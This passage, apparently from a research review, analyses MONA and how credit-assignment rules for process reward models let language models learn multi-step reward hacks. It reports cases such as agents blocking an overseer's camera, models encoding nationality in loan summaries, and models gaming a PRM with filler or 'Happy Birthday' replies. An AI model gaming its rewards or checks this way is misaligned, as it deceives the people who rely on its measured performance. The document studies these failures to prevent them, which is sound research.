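These runs used value iteration, an exact calculation that is feasible only in small worlds. The team repeated the comparison with a neural network and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and found the same difference over ten trials of each method.

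The team then tested whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they seldom try it. This was plausible because myopic training changes what an agent explores. The agent finds good early steps sooner and then practises from there. So the team started MONA training from a policy that *always* blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. The plot shows the best of three trials, but all three followed the same pattern.

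This result is the paper's best evidence that incentives matter separately from exploration. It also goes slightly beyond the theorem, which guarantees only that training gives no reason to set up the hack. Here, training removed the hack because the overseer's approval favoured other moves. If the overseer had been indifferent between blocking the camera and heading for the hole, training would have created no pressure to stop the hack.

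### A follow-up with learned overseers

Heath, an independent researcher, revisited Camera Dropbox in March 2026 to see what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. He reran the value-iteration version, but for the original PPO comparison he used data the DeepMind team had released instead of repeating the full training runs. His PPO figures therefore quantify the original result but don't independently replicate it.

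| Agent | Training steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, released data | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the original approval, released data | about 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer combines two simple classifiers. One predicts the probability that the agent will end up doing the intended task, and the other predicts the probability that it will end up hacking. The approval for a move is the first probability minus the second.

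The zero in the bottom row is weak evidence of safety. The agent neither hacked nor did the task in almost 90% of cases. The hack requires blocking a camera before pushing in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that can't do the task would be unlikely to manage the hack under any training method. Heath makes the same point and attributes the result to too little training. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, and most configurations had only one run. With closer to a million steps, the agent might learn the task or start to hack.

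His overseer also uses a classifier trained to predict hacking, which requires someone who can already recognize hacking. MONA is supposed to work without this advantage.

### How far the results apply to reasoning training

The experiments are good evidence for the mechanism. Changing only the credit assignment changed the behaviour in three quite different tasks, and in the horizon sweep the hack appeared as the horizon extended to later rewards. It is much less clear how often this happens when developers train reasoning models.

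The coding task is the closest match to PRM scoring of a chain of thought, because the tests from step 1 determine how step 2 is scored, much as an early assumption affects the later steps a PRM scores. But the language model tasks had only two steps, while a PRM may score dozens of lines in one solution. The only long task didn't involve language. None of the experiments used a trained PRM. In the coding task, a general-purpose language model graded the tests using written instructions, and its grades had only a tenth of the weight of the code score.

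In process-supervised reasoning, later rewards may come mostly from the PRM too. A hack would then have to raise the PRM's scores for later steps, and these experiments don't show whether that would be easier or harder than passing a rigged test.

In their post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make the hacking easy to observe and to get it to appear with simple training. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, since the test needs a setting where the problem occurs. But it means that the hacking rates aren't evidence of how common such hacks are elsewhere.

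A fourth task, which the team moved to an appendix, shows that agents don't always learn the hack under ordinary training. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its price limit and what it paid. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training, credit from later steps made this collusion worth learning, and rewards jumped when the agents tried it. But they always drifted back to competing, just as they did under MONA. The team suspects that the complicated learning set-up was the cause.

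Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old and fairly weak model. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations and had started with more complex coding tasks, but the agents at the time didn't explore sensibly enough for the training to work. He conceded that nobody would build a coding agent the way the paper does, and he expected realistic versions to be much easier with newer models. Stronger models would probably find multi-step hacks faster under ordinary training. They might also be better at exploiting whatever a single step allows, so it is hard to guess how the gap between the two methods would change.

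No published study appears to have replicated the comparison on another language model. Some later work covers only ordinary training. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on loan decisions with simple built-in biases, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide by nationality and rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. This supports the idea that the loan result isn't specific to Gemini, but the study was about what models disclose and did not test whether myopic training would have helped.

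*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) comes closer to process supervision. A reward model scored each of the agent's replies in a conversation, given everything said so far, and the agent trained on the average of those scores. The scores kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark first improved and then fell, so scoring every step did not prevent reward hacking. However, the agent's tricks included asking several questions at once and offering the user a list of options, which also appeared in training on single replies. These look like single-step hacks, which MONA would not prevent.

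Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured what happens to individual steps when training rewards only the end result. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a multi-turn coding task and tracked how many tests the code from each turn passed. During training, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331, while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.097. Starting from the same point in a task, the trained model wrote better code than the original model only 46.8% of the time.

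Credit from later steps permits this kind of trade, in which the model accepts worse steps for a better total. But the trade need not involve hacking. When Zhu and colleagues planted an error in the previous turn, the trained model did better than the original 67.3% of the time. The trained model may have become good at fixing mistakes, and so had less need to avoid them.

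## How training algorithms pass step rewards back to earlier steps

Whether training with a PRM meets the horizon condition depends on the formula that turns step scores into credit. Most researchers who design such formulas want roughly the opposite of what the condition requires, because they want to find the early step that deserves credit for a later success. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the field up to July 2026 and found 56 methods whose main contribution is a new way to spread a signal derived from the outcome across a model's actions.

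The earlier two-step example makes the formulas easy to compare. The honest lemma scores 0.8 and leads to a second step worth 0.5, while the rigged simplification scores 0.7 and leads to a second step worth 1.0.

### PPO and GRPO

PPO gives step t this credit, in its simplest form:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … − V(sₜ)

A second network, called the critic, produces V(sₜ), a forecast of the return from situation sₜ. Subtracting this forecast makes training steadier but doesn't change which step training favours, because the forecast is the same whatever the model writes next. Training therefore still favours the rigged simplification whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.2.

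PPO usually has another setting, λ, which controls how far the credit relies on later rewards themselves and how far on the critic. With λ at 0, the credit becomes

rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Lowering λ doesn't make PPO myopic. No later reward appears in this formula, but V(sₜ₊₁) forecasts those rewards. Once the critic has learned that the rigged simplification leads to a score of 1.0, the simplification again beats the lemma by 1.7 to 1.3 when γ is 1.

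Setting the discount factor γ to 0 would stop rewards from passing back to earlier steps, but it would also stop them from reaching earlier tokens (words or fragments of words) in the same step. This is because PPO normally treats each token a language model writes as a separate action. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts each step's reward on the step's last token, so with γ at 0 the tokens before it would receive no credit. Myopic training has to let credit pass freely within a step but stop it at the step boundary. Farquhar and colleagues did this by splitting trajectories into one-step episodes.

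Discounting by token also makes γ hard to interpret. A γ of 0.99 shrinks a reward 160 tokens later to about a fifth of its value, even though it seems to discount very little, so long steps could bring the example close to its threshold. This protection would be a side effect of the length of the model's steps, and it disappears when γ is 1.

GRPO, a popular alternative, does without a critic. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and training compares them with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version for step rewards. It first normalizes every step score by subtracting the average of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Writing r̃ for a normalized score and n for the number of steps, the credit for step t is

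r̃ₜ + r̃ₜ₊₁ + … + r̃ₙ

There is no discounting, so a score 50 steps later counts as much for a step as that step's own score. If the group contains only the honest solution and the rigged one, the average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18.

| | Normalized step 1 | Normalized step 2 | Credit to step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lemma | 0.28 | −1.39 | −1.11 |
| Rigged simplification | −0.28 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

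The PRM gives the honest lemma the higher score at step 1, but training makes the lemma less likely. In an experiment with a small model, the DeepSeek team found that GRPO worked better with step scores than with a single score per solution. The comparison measured performance and did not check for hacks. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) builds on the same cumulative sum.

Some methods give the whole response one number instead of summing step rewards. One baseline in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) averages the PRM's scores, combines the average with a reward for the right answer, and assigns the result to every token. In the example, the averages are 0.65 for the honest solution and 0.85 for the rigged one. Averaging removes the reward for simply writing more steps, but an early step still gets more credit when later ones score well.

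### Min-form credit

Cheng and colleagues noticed a mismatch in how people use PRMs. When a PRM ranks finished solutions, the usual practice is to judge each solution by its *lowest* step score, because one bad step can ruin an argument. Reinforcement learning adds the scores up instead. Their method, PURE, brings the minimum into training. If step w has the lowest score in the solution, the credit for step t is

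min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Under min-form credit, the lemma gets 0.5, the lowest score in the honest solution (at step 2). The simplification gets 0.7, the lowest score in the rigged solution (at step 1), so the hack receives more credit.

The min-form rule does stop some hacks from being rewarded more than honest solutions. With scores between 0 and 1, a step can never receive more than its own score, however well the later steps go. If the PRM had given the rigged simplification 0.45, the min-form rule would have favoured the honest lemma by 0.5 to 0.45, while the sum would still have favoured the hack by 1.45 to 1.3. A set-up step has to score higher than the worst step of the honest solution, but a subtle hack can do that.

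The way PURE implements the minimum creates a further problem. The code multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for low scores, and then adds up the results as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

As T approaches 0, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1 in training. At that value, the lemma's credit is 0.51 and the simplification's is 0.71, so the approximation is close.

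But every weight depends on every score in the solution. If a developer kept this code and credited step 1 only with its own transformed reward, the lemma would get 0.04 and the simplification 0.67. The lemma gets less because step 2 scored lower and received most of the weight. The transformation breaks the source condition, so no longer passing later rewards back to earlier steps wouldn't restore the guarantee.

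### The failures in PURE's training runs

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on OpenAI's human step labels, so outcome-based labels didn't cause the hacks they found. They then used the PRM's scores to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition-style problems.

With summed credit, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With min-form credit and step scores alone, the best saved version of the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding correct answers alone. Also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems raised this to 53.3%.

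The paper explains the difference with a nine-step response from training. In the first three, the model only plans, which the paper calls "thinking". In the other six, it tries to solve the problem and makes mistakes.

| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | Min-form credit (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
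| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summed credit strongly encourages the thinking steps and discourages all the solving steps, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored well. The model learned to plan at length and never solve anything. One response lists seven things to do with a trigonometric expression but does none of them.

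Cheng and colleagues blame the summation, and passing credit between steps clearly made the problem worse. It turned a score of 0.97 into a credit of 2.54 and penalized step 4 for later mistakes. It also rewarded stopping early, since the three thinking steps alone add up to 2.71, more than the full response earned.

But the PRM already scored thinking steps higher than solving steps, with averages of 0.90 and about −0.03, so a model that earned only each step's own score would also have reason to keep thinking. The failure looks more like a repeated single-step hack than a multi-step one. PURE's experiments can't show how much of it would remain under myopic training, because both rules they compare break the horizon condition.

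The model learned to write everything as one enormous step because of the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts to see whether a response did better than expected. Cheng and colleagues tried using the other responses' average reward per step as the baseline. If the other responses each have five steps and a total transformed reward of 0.7, the baseline is 0.14. A five-step response with the same total then gets 0.7 − 5 × 0.14 = 0 for its first step, while a one-step response gets 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.56.

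This failure depends on credit passing between steps, because the baseline is subtracted from the first step's return again for every step that follows. If each step earned only its own PRM score minus one baseline, later steps would not lower the first step's return. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by calculating the baseline over tokens instead.

In this episode, the training code split responses into steps at blank lines, and the model produced a single-step response by leaving them out. A myopic guarantee would cover nothing inside such a response. Developers who rely on the guarantee should set the step boundaries themselves or use boundaries the model can't remove.

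Min-form training with step scores alone also failed, at around update 270. The model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scored these replies highly because it couldn't detect that no solution would follow. This is a single-step hack, so myopic training wouldn't remove it. Min-form credit probably adds to the incentive to give such short replies, though, because another step can lower the minimum score but never raise it.

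The last collapse happened in a run that combined correct-answer rewards with step rewards at twice the usual strength. At update 361, some long, very repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and by update 365 training had collapsed. Giving these responses no reward barely helped, because the model began producing forms of repetition that the detector missed. The PRM also missed them, and its training data contained no such patterns. The correct-answer reward mattered most here because it applied to every token in the response, including the repeated lines.

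### The Clip and Delta mechanisms

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, rewarding each response with the sum of its process reward model (PRM) scores plus a reward for the right answer. The model learned to add pointless steps. One response opens with lines such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and ends with emoji and lines such as "Step nothing", which it scored at 0.13. The response's return was 146.42, and since no score can exceed 1, it must have had over 140 steps.

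Summing step rewards causes the worst of this filler. Training on each step's own score would discourage a step that scores 0.13, because that is far below a real step at 0.9. When the scores are summed, however, any positive score raises the total and passes credit back to the steps before it. "Understand pattern" scores 0.98, so it would do well under either rule.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip picks a threshold η and replaces each score with

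min(rₜ − η, 0)

Good steps now get zero reward and bad steps get a negative reward, so adding extra steps can't raise the total. But training still adds later rewards to each step's credit. With the threshold η at 0.75, the honest lemma's credit is −0.25 and the rigged simplification's is −0.05. No threshold gives the lemma more credit than the simplification, and at 0.5 or below both get zero.

Delta subtracts the *next* step's score from each step's score. In a solution with n steps, the adjusted rewards are

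rₜ − rₜ₊₁ for steps before n − 1, then rₙ₋₁ for step n − 1, and 0 for step n

The last step gets no process reward because the reward for the right answer already covers it. Without discounting, the sum from step t onwards is

(rₜ − rₜ₊₁) + (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ₊₂) + … + (rₙ₋₂ − rₙ₋₁) + rₙ₋₁ = rₜ

In the sum, every later score is added once and subtracted once, so only the step's own score is left. If the example has a third line that states the answer, the honest lemma's adjusted reward is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the next step adds 0.5, for a total of 0.8. The rigged simplification gets 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, and the next step adds 1.0, for a total of 0.7, so the honest lemma has the higher total.

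So Delta makes the process term myopic, even though it is used with ordinary PPO, which is not myopic. Gao and colleagues prove the result and point out that future process rewards don't affect a step's return, but their aim was to bound the total process reward so that the model couldn't inflate it with filler. They don't present the result as protection against multi-step hacks.

The cancellation is fragile. With a discount factor below 1, the credit for step t becomes

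rₜ − (1 − γ)(rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … )

with the sum running up to step n − 1. Later scores now count *against* the step, which gives the model a reason to make its own later steps score badly. At γ = 0, the usual setting for myopic training, the credit is rₜ − rₜ₊₁ and the problem is at its worst. Delta also needs an algorithm that credits each step only with rewards from that point on. If every step received the total for the whole response, they would all get the first step's score. And when PPO relies partly on its critic, the later scores cancel only to the extent that the critic's forecasts are accurate.

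The reward for the right answer is still there. The full credit for every step before the last is

αrₜ + the reward for a correct final answer

where α is the weight on the process term. In the experiments α was 1 and a correct answer earned 5, so most of the available reward still flowed back from the end of the solution to its beginning. Delta meets the horizon condition for step scores and breaks it for the outcome.

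| Rewards used to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and summed PRM scores | 11.16% after one pass through the data |
| Correct answers and summed, normalized PRM scores | 29.66% after two passes, 12.36% after five |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68% |
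| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The comparison between summed scores and Delta comes close to a MONA experiment with a real PRM. Both runs used the same kind of step scores and the same reward for correct answers, and the main difference was whether later step scores reached earlier steps. Training collapsed with summed scores but not with Delta. The horizon condition may not be the reason, because Clip also prevented the collapse while still passing credit back to earlier steps. Bounding the total was enough to stop this particular hack. Gao and colleagues weren't looking for early steps that rig later ones, so the results don't show whether Delta prevents those.

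Delta alone was also only 0.1 percentage points better than training on correct answers. Adding Clip helped a little more, but it could weaken the protection in the running example. With a threshold of 0.7 or lower, the honest lemma and the rigged simplification both get zero, which removes the small difference that favoured the lemma.

### Turn-level returns in agent training

Agents that use tools have natural step boundaries, because each turn ends when the tool responds. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, adapted GRPO to this setting and called the result MT-GRPO. At each turn before the last, the training compares several possible actions from the same situation and normalizes their rewards, which gives each action an advantage Aₜ. The final answer has an advantage of its own, Aᴼ. In a task with K turns,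 the credit for turn t is

Aₜ + αAₜ₊₁ + α²Aₜ₊₂ + … + α^(K−t)Aᴼ

Here α is a discount between 0 and 1. At α = 0, each turn gets only its own advantage and the last turn gets only the outcome, as MONA calls for. At any higher value, earlier turns also get credit from later ones.

Normalizing each turn separately also weakens the hack in the example. When only the two solutions are compared, the honest lemma gets +1 at the first turn and −1 at the second, and the rigged simplification gets the reverse. With α = 1, both get zero total credit, because normalization gives a difference of 0.1 at one turn the same weight as a difference of 0.5 at another. With a smaller α, the honest lemma gets more credit. But if the rigged step improves two later turns, its total credit at α = 1 is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so normalization no longer cancels its advantage.

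Wei and colleagues tested MT-GRPO on a two-turn task in which Qwen2.5-7B searched Wikipedia and then answered a question. It scored 0.50 for exact answers, against 0.33 for a version that merged all the rewards into one total. The gain came from distinguishing between the turns. A myopic rule also does this, but the reported comparison doesn't include a myopic version.

The name MT-GRPO now refers to several rules. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives the formula without a discount. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses the name for a method that gives every turn the same credit, based on the reward for the whole trajectory. Checking whether a system meets the horizon condition therefore requires reading its formula.

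*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with the advantage from the final result and uses process scores only to weight each turn's share of it. The weights are always positive, so every turn in a failed attempt gets negative credit, even if the turn itself was good.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, show why developers want credit to flow back. Their agents work in simulated apps, where automatic checks decide whether a task is complete. The training reruns the checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any progress. If Φₜ is the share of checks passed after turn t, T is the last turn, R is the outcome reward and c is a constant, the return from turn t is

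R + c(Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁)

A turn's return is the outcome plus all the progress still to come. In the paper's example, an agent has to change one alarm and switch off two others. It reads the list of alarms, changes the first, switches off the second and never switches off the third. Reading the list makes no progress, so that turn's own reward is 0, but its return is 0.33 because two useful turns follow.

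The agent needs to read the list, but a myopic rule based on progress alone would never reward it for doing so. MONA would need an overseer who recognizes that reading the list is useful. Passing credit back from later steps doesn't require that judgement, but it would equally reward an early turn that tampered with something the checks rely on.

Ma and colleagues also found that lowering the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.95 cut the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for their small, medium and large models. They attributed the drop to what they call a length tax, in which each extra turn delays later rewards and so reduces the credit given to earlier turns. This teaches the agent to rush hard tasks.

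The length tax is 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. It is zero when γ is 1, and also when γ is 0 (myopic training), because later rewards then have no value to lose. The result is therefore not evidence that shorter horizons hurt in general or that myopic training would hurt most, though myopic training has other drawbacks. It does explain why developers of agents are moving towards γ = 1, where the horizon condition fails completely.

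### Rules that keep credit within a step

A few recent methods do meet the horizon condition. *MTDrive* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving model that plans a path for the next few seconds, receives simulator feedback about likely collisions, and then revises the plan. Each turn's score goes only to that turn's tokens, and training compares it only with scores from the same turn in other attempts. *MTDrive* does this to make learning more efficient, because under ordinary GRPO a poor first turn could earn credit from a good second one. MONA requires the same restriction on credit. The restriction suits this task because each turn produces a complete plan that the simulator can score immediately, so the model has little need for preparatory turns.

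*Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a method called SWiRL. SWiRL first has a model produce tens of thousands of trajectories, then cuts each one into pieces that end at a single action. During training, the model writes a new action for each stored situation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judges it from the context so far. In the paper's formula, each action receives only its own score, although the paper describes the objective as an expected *sum* of step rewards. The new action never becomes part of a later situation, because all the situations come from the stored data.

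SWiRL improved Gemma 2 27B from 58.6 to 67.8 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, so training on each step's own score can produce useful gains. Goldie and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that passes credit back to earlier steps, so we don't know how leaving this out affected the score.

The table compares the rules on the running example. For Delta, it includes the extra line that states the answer and omits the reward for a correct answer.

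| Rule | Credit to honest lemma | Credit to rigged simplification | Horizon condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without discounting, before subtracting the forecast | 1.3 | 1.7 | Fails |
| GRPO with process supervision | −1.11 | 1.11 | Fails |
| Average score for the whole response | 0.65 | 0.85 | Fails |
| Min-form (PURE) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Fails, but limits the gain from a hack |
| Clip, with η = 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 | Fails, but removes the reward for padding |
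| MT-GRPO with α = 1 | 0 | 0 | Fails, but weakens this hack |
| Delta without discounting | 0.8 | 0.7 | Holds for step scores, fails for the final answer |
| Each step's own score, as in SWiRL | 0.8 | 0.7 | Holds |

MTDrive's rule and MT-GRPO with α = 0 also meet the condition, although both normalize the scores first. None of these methods was designed to prevent multi-step hacks, so a later developer tuning for performance could easily break the condition, for example by raising α in MT-GRPO or adding a discount to Delta.

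## Step rewards derived from final outcomes

A rule like SWiRL's stops credit at the step boundary, but a step's score can still contain information about later steps. Whether it does depends on how developers make the PRM's training labels. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists three common ways to label a step: people read it, a program samples many completions from that step and counts how many succeed, or a large language model judges it directly. Some newer PRMs use no step labels and learn only from which complete solutions succeeded.

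### Roll-out labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, wanted to train PRMs without paying annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, they gave the problem and the steps so far to another model, called the completer, which finished the solution eight times. They considered two labels:

soft label = correct completions / all completions

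hard label = 1 if at least one completion is correct, otherwise 0

The team used LLemma-7B, a small mathematics model, as the completer and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. Training Mistral-7B with PPO and the resulting PRM raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while training it with an outcome-trained reward model raised it to 81.8%.

Later work reduced the computation needed to label steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error in a failed solution, starting from the middle. If no completion from there succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half. Roll-out labels were still in use in October 2026, when *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applied them to a model that writes software tests. The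 team checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10%.

A roll-out label records what happened after a step, so it violates the source condition by design. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA's restriction on approval rules out Math-Shepherd, among other methods.

In the running example, suppose the completer does as well as the model did, so half of its completions pass the answer check after the honest lemma and all of them pass after the rigged simplification. The simplification can lead to the right answer even though its symmetry argument is false, because the minimum may happen to lie where a equals b. The soft labels are 0.5 for the lemma and 1.0 for the simplification. A learner that credits each step only with its own score now picks the simplification, whereas it picked the lemma when the grader scored the lemma 0.8 and the simplification 0.7.

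Hard labels weaken this effect. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds after the lemma is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, so both steps almost always get a label of 1, and training rewards them about equally. On a harder problem, where only 5% of completions succeed after the lemma, the lemma gets a label of 1 only about 34% of the time, so the simplification again gets a higher reward on average. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these fit the usual way of training language models.

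They also acknowledged that their definition of quality introduces some noise, as final-answer labels do when a solution reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning. But this noise systematically favours any step that makes the answer check easier to pass, whether or not the step is sound.

A PRM trained on roll-outs and then frozen passes a literal reading of the causal test from the MONA proof. Its score for step 1 depends only on the text up to step 1, so the causal diagram has no arrow from step 2 to the reward for step 1. The hack still returns because the score already contains a forecast of the *measured* result. Training therefore rewards the model for writing whatever would have helped the completer, even though it doesn't reward the model for helping its own later steps.

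### From repeated labelling to ordinary reinforcement learning

Roll-out labels estimate a quantity that reinforcement learning already uses. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the procedure as approximating the probability of reaching a correct solution from a given situation. If μ is the completer, s the situation and a the next step, the soft label estimates

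Q_μ(s, a) = the probability that μ reaches a passing answer from s after step a

Reinforcement learning calls this a Q-function. It depends on μ because a better completer would succeed more often. Myopic training on the label produces a new policy:

π₁(s) = the step a with the highest Q_μ(s, a)

This is one round of *policy improvement*, so by a standard theorem π₁ will pass the answer check at least as often as μ from any starting situation. Theorem C.4 in the MONA paper applies this result to approval. If the approval for a step is the reward an expert policy would go on to collect, an agent trained with MONA gets at least as much reward as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an advantage over imitation, which can only match the expert. But the theorem concerns measured reward, so if the measurement is flawed, part of the improvement may be a hack.

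Now suppose the developer labels the steps again with π₁ as the completer, and trains on the new labels:

π₂(s) = the step a with the highest Q_π₁(s, a)

Repeating this is called *policy iteration*. With exact labels and optimization, no round makes the policy worse, and the process stops only when the policy is optimal for the outcome reward. A task with k steps needs at most k rounds, because the first round makes the policy optimal at the last step, the second makes it optimal at the step before, given that the last step is now optimal, and so on back to the first step.

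Theorem C.3, the existence proof from earlier, describes the end of this process, where approval based on an optimal policy leads the myopic learner to an optimal policy. Every round uses a discount factor γ of 0 and satisfies the horizon condition, but the rounds together reach the policy that ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to find, because the labels now account for long-term outcomes in place of the credit formula.

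Frozen labels allow only the first round, which limits the hacks the model can learn. One round is enough in the running example, because almost any completer would substitute one variable for the other after the rigged simplification. Other hacks need an unusual second step. Suppose a set-up step helps only if the next step uses an obscure trick that always passes the answer check. The original completer finds the trick 5% of the time, and when it doesn't, it passes the check 30% of the time.

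| Choice at step 1 | Label from the original completer | Label after one refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Honest step | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Set-up step | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335 | 1.00 |

The original labels favour the honest step. But they also teach the trick at step 2, where it has a label of 1.0 and the usual continuation has 0.3, provided the model sometimes writes the set-up step during training. Once the developer refreshes the labels, the completer knows the trick, and the set-up step gets the higher label. (The example assumes that the honest route has improved too, to 0.70.)

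Refreshing also restores the missing causal link from step 2 to step 1, but only across rounds of training. What the model learns to do at step 2 in one round changes the labels for step 1 in the next.

In real training, a PRM generalizes imperfectly from its labels, and a language model never fully optimizes its reward. Either could slow the return of a hack or introduce new hacks, so the number of rounds isn't a reliable safety margin.

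### Frozen roll-outs in the loan task

Farquhar and colleagues tested frozen roll-outs in the loan task while keeping the training myopic. A frozen policy read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision replaced a language model's rating as the approval for the summary.

The hack came back quickly. The agent slanted its summaries by nationality, as the ordinary agents did in the main experiment. This swayed the frozen decision-maker, and swapping the nationality on an application changed its decisions.

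Only the source of the approval differed, so the result is good evidence that the source condition matters in practice. But the experiment used a single two-step task, with data constructed so that the hack would be rewarded. It shows that a model trained myopically can learn a hack from frozen roll-outs, but it doesn't measure how often models learn hacks from PRMs trained on roll-outs.

The earlier check with an untrained copy of Gemini helps to explain why a frozen partner was enough. In the paper's appendix, the team turned that comparison into a measure called the learned decision advantage:

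(agent's reward − frozen copy's reward) / agent's reward

If an agent earns 0.4 and the copy earns 0.2 from the same summaries, the agent has an advantage of 50%. For ordinary agents, the advantage was low at first because the early hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Frozen roll-outs reward hacks that need little coordination.

The figure rose gradually as the hack came to depend on a model trained to interpret its signals. Roll-outs from a frozen copy wouldn't reward signals that the copy couldn't interpret, but roll-outs from a regularly refreshed copy would, because the completer would learn along with the agent. This prediction follows from the policy-iteration argument, but the experiment didn't test it.

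A high learned decision advantage isn't by itself evidence of hacking. MONA agents also reached about 50%, close to the ordinary agents' final level, because their summaries were neutral and much of their performance came from the decision step.

### Advantage labels

Some PRMs score a step by how much it *changes* the chance of success. This change is called the advantage:

A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)

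V_μ(s) is the chance that the completer μ succeeds from situation s before anyone has chosen the next step. If that chance is 0.75 at the start of the running example, the honest lemma has an advantage of −0.25 and the rigged simplification has an advantage of 0.25. Subtracting the same V_μ(s) from every candidate step's roll-out label doesn't change how the steps rank, so a myopic learner still picks the simplification.

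The difference matters when training adds up the scores. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that maximizing the total advantage of *any* policy leads to the same optimal policy as maximizing the outcome reward. The proof is simple for a chain of thought, where writing a step leads to exactly one new situation. The chance of success after step t is also the chance of success before step t + 1, so the intermediate terms cancel:

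A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = outcome reward − V_μ(s₁)

The last term is the same for every solution to the problem, so the total ranks solutions exactly as the final answer check does. A PRM built this way can give detailed feedback on each step, but the summed rewards encourage every multi-step hack that the outcome reward alone would encourage. The theorem also allows for estimation errors, whose effect grows with the number of steps.

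Plain Q-values lack this property, and Jia and colleagues constructed a task in which adding them up selects a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. As an invented example, suppose a familiar method gets labels of 0.6 and 0.6 for its first two steps and then gives the right answer 60% of the time. An unfamiliar method gets 0.2 and 0.2 because the completer usually fails to finish it correctly, but the model being trained always succeeds. Adding the average final reward to the labels gives totals of 1.8 and 1.4, so training would push the model toward the worse method. If the chance of success at the start is 0.4, adding up advantages instead gives 0.2 and 0.6, and training would push the model toward the better method.

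Jia and colleagues conclude that the advantage is the theoretically justified choice because it preserves the optimum of the outcome reward. This is a sound reason to use it if the answer check can be trusted. But if a multi-step hack can pass the check, the optimum may itself be a hack, and preserving it is a problem. The faults of summed Q-values don't protect against such hacks either, since they depend on where the completer is weak rather than on whether a step is sound.

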